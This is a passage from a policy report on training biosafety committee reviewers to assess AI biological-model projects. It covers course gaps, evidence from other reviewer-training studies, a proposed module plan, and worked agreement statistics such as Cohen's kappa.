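| CITI course for IBC members | Under a day; part of a $1,080 site subscription | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| ABSA's 2026 AI webinar | 2 hours; $175 or $265 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| ABSA's risk assessment courses | 8 hours; typically $795 or $995 | No | No | No | No | No |
| WHO dual-use course | 3 hours; free | No | No | No | No | Partly |
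| EBRC Malice Analysis | 4 hours; by arrangement | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EBRC lesson plans | 45 to 90 minutes; free | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence-screening course | Recorded; free | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Harvard–Yale mock review | Part of a two-day meeting | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The clearest gap is training in how to read a model description, but it may also be the easiest to fill. Terms such as "weights", "training data" and "fine-tuning" mean much the same in biology as in other fields, so a general introduction to machine learning would help, and many universities already teach one. Such a course would not cover why predicting a virus's host range matters more than predicting its shape, but a bacteriologist may already know that.

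Estimating a model's capability before it is trained is a more serious gap. In a Malice Analysis workshop, people consider what somebody could do with a project, but they don't compare a proposed model with public ones or attach a probability to the result. The material on training data is also thin. Ariana's case shows that data can be sensitive in itself, and the screening course teaches people to recognise worrying sequences. Neither covers the Biosecurity Data Levels, which are newer than both.

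There may also be few teachers. Schroeder taught both ABSA's 2025 introduction to AI and its 2026 webinar on chatbots. Benjamin Fontes of Yale wrote several of CITI's biosafety modules and co-hosted the Harvard–Yale symposium. It would be risky for a national training effort to depend on a handful of people.

### Whether the training works

In 2023 a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology asked what good biosafety training looks like, and course providers still offer little evidence to answer the question. They mostly report how many people took part, passed a quiz or liked the course. The descriptions of ABSA's courses and EBRC's workshops include no results showing that participants make better decisions afterward.

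WHO's course had more than 1,000 enrolments by late September 2026 and had produced 237 certificates, according to the Pandora Report. Fewer than a quarter of those who enrolled had finished, though some may still have been taking it. These figures show interest in the subject, but they do not measure how well the graduates would review a project.

Participant surveys are not much more informative. ICGEB's *Training on Pathogen Detection for Experts from Central Asia & Mongolia* reports that participants' feedback indicated that a course had met its objectives and that they particularly valued the laboratory sessions. The announcement gives no figures, and people can enjoy a course without learning much from it.

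Quizzes measure knowledge more directly, but passing one may not require much of it. Pirbright sets a pass mark of 70 per cent on a multiple-choice quiz after each part of its course. If a quiz had ten questions with four options each, someone who knew six answers and guessed the other four would need only one correct guess to pass, and would have about a 68 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.75⁴). Even a perfect score would mainly show that someone remembers the rules and definitions, while the hard part of reviewing a model is applying them to something unfamiliar.

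Signature Science used a better design for its screening course, asking participants the same questions before and after. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from having already seen the questions. People who give up halfway may also never complete the second survey, which would make the course look more effective than it was. Ternus told participants that the surveys would help her team win funding, so the team had a stake in the results.

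Teaching people to fill in forms may not be enough, since detailed questions barely changed students' ratings in the iGEM study. But those students had no teacher and no discussion of their mistakes, so a good course might do better.

The case for dual-use education rests mostly on expert opinion. Zhang classifies the support for a recommendation on continuous learning and international collaboration as "consensus-based", and classifies the support for institutional oversight the same way. The consensus may well be right, since a reviewer who has never heard of an information hazard is unlikely to spot one. But making a course compulsory does not ensure that people learn from it. Biosafety training is compulsory for laboratory work in the United States, and Olsen and Lee observe that some trainees do only the minimum needed to comply.

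## Building a course for reviewers and testing whether it works

A course for biosafety reviewers should teach them to ask sensible questions about a computational project, assign it to the right category and tell when they need an expert. They don't have to learn to build models, any more than the public health official on an IBC has to learn to clone a gene. The course would probably fit into one long day or a few short sessions, but it is less certain to improve reviewers' decisions. Nobody appears to have trained reviewers for this job and measured the results, and the gains from training other kinds of reviewers have often been modest.

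### What training has done for other reviewers

Even a very short course can improve how reviewers score proposals. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or skip an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale that NIH uses to score grant proposals. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals. Those who had seen the video got 74 per cent right, against 35 per cent for the others. They also agreed more with each other, with a reliability of 0.89 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Experienced reviewers were no more accurate than novices, although they considered themselves more familiar with the scale.

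The task was much easier than a real review, because nobody read a proposal and the researchers took the descriptions word for word from NIH's definitions of the scores. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 summary of ten randomised trials, calls it uncertain whether the same video had any effect on agreement, and concludes that training may do little or nothing for the quality of peer review in general. In one trial with 418 reviewers, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, so even the trained reviewers missed nearly two thirds.

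The closest model for an IBC course is a German course for doctors who check the quality of medical reports on whether people are fit to work. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) describes the three-day course, which had nine learning objectives and a detailed manual for instructors. Practice took up about three quarters of the teaching time. Groups of up to 12 rated the same reports, compared their ratings and discussed the differences until they reached a consensus.

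Afterwards, 26 newly trained doctors each rated three more reports alone. On the main question, whether a report's reasoning held up, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for 19 doctors who had taken an older, looser course. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.39 for the newly trained doctors and 0.12 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and 0.39 is well below the 0.7 that the researchers consider adequate. The researchers also did not assign the doctors to the two courses at random. The 19 doctors seem to be the same group that had scored 0.37 on a set of 20 reports in an earlier evaluation, so their 0.12 may be partly due to the particular three reports they received.

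Some small studies report better results. *Effect of standardized training*, a pilot with four inexperienced raters, compared their judgements of 56 clinical trials with those of experienced assessors. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 across the questions after minimal training, and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. Each group had only two people, so one careful rater could account for much of the difference. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, training raised the reliability of ratings of doctors' teaching from 0.04 to 0.64. But those raters were scoring things they could observe, such as whether the teacher encouraged further learning. Reviewers can't observe what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they have to estimate it.

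Food inspectors in King County, Washington, learned from their ordinary work. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, randomly assigned half the inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting restaurants with a colleague. Each pair visited the same restaurant but scored it separately, and they disagreed about identical conditions nearly 60 per cent of the time. The inspectors then discussed the most confusing rules at weekly meetings, often using photographs from the field.

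Inspectors in this group later varied less in their results and recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations, mainly because the most lenient inspectors became stricter. The trial counted violations, not cases of food poisoning, so it is better evidence that the inspectors became more consistent than that they became more accurate. Still, the result is encouraging for biosafety committees, which could do something similar with projects they already have to review.

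Telling reviewers how their scores compare with everyone else's seems to be less useful. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to receive either a personal report on their scoring or general information about the committee's scoring. The personal reports did not make reviewers agree more closely on proposals' scores, but 17 of the 18 people who answered a question about the reports wanted another one.

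### The course module by module

The following plan borrows the German emphasis on practice. It takes eight and a half hours, and nobody has tested it.

| Module | Aim | Exercise | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and rules (45 min) | Say which rules cover a project and who must see it | Sort eight project summaries into laboratory, computational and mixed | Seven of eight right, with every mixed project identified |
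| 2. Model descriptions (90 min) | State what goes in, what comes out and what the model builds on | Read two descriptions, each with three important facts missing | Both outputs right, and five of the six gaps found |
| 3. Training data (60 min) | Spot data that could teach a worrying trait | Assign Biosecurity Data Levels to six datasets | Five of six right, and nothing at level 3 or 4 rated below 3 |
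| 4. Capability (90 min) | Estimate what a model will do by comparing it with older ones | Give a probability range for three proposals | Two of three ranges overlap the experts' range, none is wider than 40 points, and each has a reason |
| 5. Release and conditions (60 min) | Match conditions to the risk | Rewrite two release plans | Each plan deals with the main risk and is something the team could afford |
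| 6. Information hazards (45 min) | Record a concern without spreading it | Edit mock minutes for publication | No sensitive detail remains, but the reason for the decision does |
| 7. Sorting and referral (120 min) | Decide whether to clear a project, review it or call an expert | Judge 12 cases alone, then discuss them | No worrying case cleared, at most one harmless case flagged, and both expert cases referred |

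The first module should define key terms. Participants in the National Academies workshop wanted a shared definition of "risk", and microbiologists and programmers will also need to agree on the meaning of "agent", which can refer to a pathogen or an AI system.

A project description in the second module might read, "We will fine-tune a public model on yeast genomes to predict how fast dough rises, and share it when we publish." A good reviewer would ask which model the team is using, where the dough measurements came from, and whether "share" means releasing the weights or putting the model on a web page. She would then clear the project, because none of the likely answers would make it dangerous. This example would give reviewers the practice they need in asking questions and then clearing a project.

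The fourth module limits how wide a trainee's range can be because an answer of "between 0 and 100 per cent" is always right. Trainees should receive a page on two earlier models with each proposal, since the skill is in making the comparison and they can look up the facts. This module may be hardest for virologists, many of whom want laboratory results first.

Suppose the 12 cases in the last module include three worrying ones, seven harmless ones and two that need an expert. A reviewer who flags everything will fail on the harmless cases, but one who catches only 70 per cent of worrying projects still has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of catching all three. A pass should therefore qualify a reviewer only to review projects alongside a colleague, and she could work more independently after a few dozen cases.

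### Versions for different members

Biosafety officers should take everything, plus an extra hour to practise the final check before a model's release.

Committee scientists can replace the first module with a page of notes and skip what they already know. The bioinformatician on the hypothetical committee could start with the exercise on model descriptions and, if she passed, spend the time saved on information hazards, which she knows less about. The bacteriologist should do all of the second module but needs less help with the third.

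Lay members could take modules 1, 6 and 7 and a 45-minute version of module 2, which would take a little over four hours in total. They should judge the final cases in a group with scientists. To pass, they might need to ask one question about each case that the investigator could answer and that might change the decision. "Who would use this if it worked?" is often a good one.

Some evidence suggests that lay people affect decisions when they have a real part in them. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that added patients and other non-scientists to the second phase of its reviews. Only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 after the first phase. The non-scientists seemed to score more critically than the scientists, but the two groups agreed closely after discussion. The study had no comparison group, so the lay members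 may not have caused all of the change. Participants also raised concerns about a hierarchy among reviewers and about the non-scientists' technical expertise. A biosafety committee's chair could reduce the effect of hierarchy by asking lay members to speak before the virologist.

### Anchoring examples

Besides training, Hanke and colleagues suggest three ways to make reviews more consistent: standard criteria with anchoring examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised registry of past decisions.

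An anchoring example is a finished case that shows what a rating means. If a form asks for a risk rating from 1 to 5, the words "moderate risk" beside the 3 will mean different things to different people. A half-page description of a project that experts rated 3, with their reasons, gives everyone the same point of comparison for a new project. The invented enzyme, epidemic and flu projects from earlier in this report could serve as anchors once a panel has rated them. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that NIH has considered a similar idea for grant panels, which could use "benchmark applications" as a guide.

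The most useful anchors are close to the boundary between two ratings, since hardly anyone confuses a 1 with a 5. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 hospital inspectors in England to rate ten short descriptions of services. For one description, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good". An anchor on each side of that boundary would have helped more than another example of an outstanding hospital.

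Categories need as much care as ratings. The same inspectors agreed fairly well on how good a service was (0.79 on a chance-corrected scale) but much less on whether the description was about safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership (0.34). A form for computational research that asks reviewers to separate "severity" from "range of pathogens" could have the same problem, so its designers should check that reviewers can tell the questions apart.

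Anchor examples can also mislead reviewers who judge projects by surface similarity. If the only high-risk example is about flu, reviewers may rate every flu project high. It would be better to write anchors in pairs that share a topic but differ in risk, such as a flu model that forecasts hospital admissions and one that predicts which strains will escape immunity.

### Two reviewers for each case

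Double review only works as a check if both reviewers write down their ratings before they talk. If either reviewer's concern is enough to send a project on, the pair will miss fewer worrying projects than one reviewer would. For example, if each reviewer catches 80 per cent of worrying projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 96 per cent and wrongly flag 19 per cent.

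The extra false alarms make double review a poor choice for the short form that every computational project fills in. At the hypothetical university with 392 harmless projects a year, false alarms would rise from about 39 to about 74. Double review makes more sense for the flagged projects, where a mistake is more serious.

Two reviewers who took the same course may miss the same problems, so their mistakes will not be fully independent. A pair with different backgrounds, such as a virologist and a bioinformatician, should do better than two virologists.

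Larger groups are more consistent still. Boyd and colleagues used their inspectors' answers to simulate teams that decided by majority vote. Agreement on categories rose from 0.34 for individuals to 0.46 for teams of three and 0.55 for teams of five. Universities are unlikely to assign five trained reviewers to every flagged model, but three might be reasonable for the one or two worst cases a year.

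### A registry of past decisions

Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to use the registry to see how their peers handled similar projects and what conditions they set. They also want to use it to measure how often reviewers agree, and to rewrite criteria that reviewers often disagree on. To make this possible, each entry has to keep both reviewers' original ratings. If a committee records only its final decision, the entry won't show whether the reviewers disagreed.

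An entry could also give the type of model, the data level, the release plan and the conditions, with the outcome added a year later. Removing names will not always make an entry anonymous. If only four American laboratories build a certain kind of flu model, a short description is enough to identify the applicant. The registry could publish entries in batches after a delay, describe the science in broad terms, and restrict the most sensitive cases to vetted users, since a public list of worrying projects could help people who intend harm.

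Early entries will probably have too much influence. If the first university to review a new kind of project is too strict, many others may copy its decision because they have no other precedent. Whoever runs the registry should label entries as records of what committees decided, and keep them separate from the anchoring examples that an expert panel has checked.

### Writing cases without spreading hazards

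Practitioners in Reno wanted detailed real cases, but details about biological models are sometimes hazardous to share. Hanke and colleagues suggest using both hypothetical cases and historical ones, in which reviewers work out how an early review might have changed what a developer did.

Historical cases are more convincing than invented ones, and developers have already made some of their decisions public, such as leaving viral data out of ESM3. Trainees should see only what the developer knew at the start, or hindsight will make the answer obvious. Invented cases are easier to keep safe, and the writer can change one fact at a time to see whether people decide differently.

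Most of the difficulty in a case can come from the paperwork, without any dangerous biology. A writer can leave out the base model, make the release plan contradict the budget, or have the investigator add a dataset halfway through. Where a case does need a worrying capability, a description such as "predicts which changes would help the virus escape immunity" is enough for a reviewer. The case doesn't need to name mutations, datasets or software settings, or explain how to carry out the misuse.

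A biosecurity specialist who did not write the cases should read them all, both separately and as a set, because details that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. For each case, she could ask whether a reader would learn anything about causing harm that was not already in the course's introduction. If so, the writer should cut that information.

At least half the cases should be ordinary, harmless projects, because trainees who find a hidden danger in every exercise will go looking for one in every real application.

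### Who writes the course, who pays and how it stays current

The writing team needs a biosafety officer, someone who builds biological models and a biosecurity specialist. It also needs a separate panel to supply reference answers. If the course has 60 cases, and each case takes the writers ten hours between them and five panel members one hour each, the preparation takes 900 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, before teaching begins.

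This is far too much for a university with eight worrying projects a year, but not for a national body. Shared materials would also be more consistent. Gillum and colleagues report that one participant in Reno wanted clearer communication from the government so that two institutions would not read the same rules in opposite ways. Locally written courses could easily lead to the same problem.

NIH is the obvious funder because it oversees the committees, and one of its institutes paid for the Reno workshop. Charities that fund biological models could also contribute, as could companies that build them, provided the companies have no say in the reference answers. Scientists who write cases will want something in return. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, told the National Academies workshop that researchers need academic credit, so the organisers could publish the cases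 that are safest to release under their writers' names.

The questions in the course should last for years, but the facts about what public models can do may be wrong within months. It would be sensible to put those facts on a separate dated sheet that expires after six months, so that a volunteer can update two pages without changing the rest. The panel should also rate the cases again every year, because some ratings will fall as public models gain the same capabilities. Ratings can also rise, since workshop participants pointed out that future developments can make risky the information that seemed safe on release.

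### A worked test of agreement

The organisers then have to test whether the course works. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers, A and B, separately judge 40 cases before the course and 40 different but equally difficult cases afterwards, either flagging each case for full review or clearing it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8 | 11 |
| Both clear | 24 | 27 |
| Only A flags | 4 | 1 |
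| Only B flags | 4 | 1 |
| **Agreement** | **80%** | **95%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 58% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.52** | **0.88** |

Eighty per cent sounds good, but two people who mostly say "clear" will often agree by accident. Before the course, each reviewer flags 12 of the 40 cases, or 30 per cent. If they flagged cases at random at that rate, they would both flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent and both clear 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent, so they would agree on 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

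kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.52, before the course and (0.95 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.88, after it. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

With only forty cases, a rough 95 per cent interval for the first kappa is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.82, and one pair of reviewers is too few to tell how the course would affect others.

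Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when flags are rare, as they would be among real projects. Suppose two reviewers look at 100 ordinary projects. Both flag one, both clear 95, and each flags two that the other clears. They agree on 96 per cent, yet kappa is only 0.31 because they would agree on 94 per cent by chance. Hesselberg and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 for their yes-or-no question because it is less sensitive to this problem. In this example, AC1 would be 0.96. Organisers should report the raw counts with either measure, and include a higher proportion of worrying cases in a test than reviewers would meet in real life.

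### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two reviewers can agree on every case and both be wrong. Suppose an expert panel had decided in advance that ten cases in each set of 40 needed full review. Both of the following results would fit the counts above.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying cases that each reviewer flags (of 10) | 8 | 6 |
| Worrying cases that at least one reviewer flags (of 10) | 9 | 6 |
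| Harmless cases that each reviewer flags (of 30) | 4 | 6 |

Agreement between the two reviewers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.52 to 0.88 while both got worse at reviewing. This could happen if the course taught them to flag anything that mentioned a virus and to pass work on bacteria and toxins, which is at level 0 in the Biosecurity Data Levels. Their disagreements before the course were also useful, because one reviewer sometimes caught a case that the other missed.

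A test therefore needs reference answers. Panel members should rate each case separately before they discuss it, and the organisers should score trainees only on cases where nearly all the panel agreed. Experienced reviewers disagreed so much about the iGEM projects that this rule could exclude many of the most interesting cases. Trainees can still discuss those cases, but their scores will overstate how well they would review real projects.

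The test also needs a comparison group. The organisers could randomly choose half the participating committees to take the course in spring and let the others take it in autumn. Everyone would take the tests at the same times, so any improvement from practice alone would show up in the group that was still waiting. To detect a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share of worrying cases that reviewers flag, each group would need to make about 150 judgements of such cases. Fifteen reviewers per group could provide these by judging ten worrying cases each, but perhaps 30 would be needed in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

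Everyone in the spring group should then take another test, with new cases, six months after the course, because a test on the same day can't show whether any improvement lasts. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial by the BMJ, a medical journal, in which reviewers who used a self-taught package found more errors, but the improvement did not seem to last.

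Committees can keep measuring consistency after the trial. In England, the Health Research Authority sends the same real application to up to about 20 research ethics committees and compares their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses one of these exercises, in which 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. They raised 130 different themes, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. Nine committees asked for changes and six rejected the study.

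IBCs could do the same with one harmless modelling project a year at very little cost, but they should be careful how they score it. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's themes that most other committees also raised. By that measure, noticing a serious problem that every other committee missed lowers a committee's score.

### How training fails

People can learn a procedure and then not use it. In a Swiss study, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, researchers trained medical experts to ask claimants about their work in a structured way, but few did. Groups whose interviewers followed the training agreed significantly more. Perhaps groups with careful interviewers would have agreed more anyway, but it is still worth reading a few real reviews after the course to see whether reviewers are doing what they practised.

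Checklists are especially easy to complete without thinking. Cochrane found that reminding journal reviewers to check a list of reporting items probably made little or no difference to the completeness of the papers. A course can discourage box-ticking by including a case in which every answer on the form is reassuring but the project is still a concern. An investigator might truthfully say that her new data contains no viruses, for example, while building on a model that someone else trained on viral data. Reviewers should also have to write a sentence explaining each decision, which is harder to do without thinking.

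A day spent on misuse is likely to make trainees flag too many harmless cases. The rise in violations recorded by the King County inspectors was probably an improvement, since some had been reluctant to record any. A similar rise among computational reviewers might only mean more false alarms. The organisers should give equal prominence to the share of harmless cases that trainees flag and the share of worrying cases they flag, and a committee should re-examine its training if the number of cases it flags suddenly doubles.

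False confidence may be worse than ignorance, because a reviewer who knows that she doesn't understand a model will ask somebody. The German doctors reported between 70 and 90 per cent confidence in using their review manual, even though their agreement was only fair. Trainees could write down how sure they are of each answer and compare this with their results. A trainee who was 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers but got only six right would see that she had been overconfident.

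Committees also lose trained members to turnover. If a committee trains six people and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, only two or three will be left after three years. Losing the bioinformatician would do the most damage. New members should take the course before they first vote on a computational project, and at least two people should know how to run the short form.

Those who stay will also lose skill, since some committees may see only one or two difficult models a year. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, an earlier study of the German reviews, recommends regular workshops in which everyone judges the same reports and compares the results with reference answers. An IBC could spend 20 minutes on a practice case at every third meeting, with members writing down their decisions before anyone speaks.
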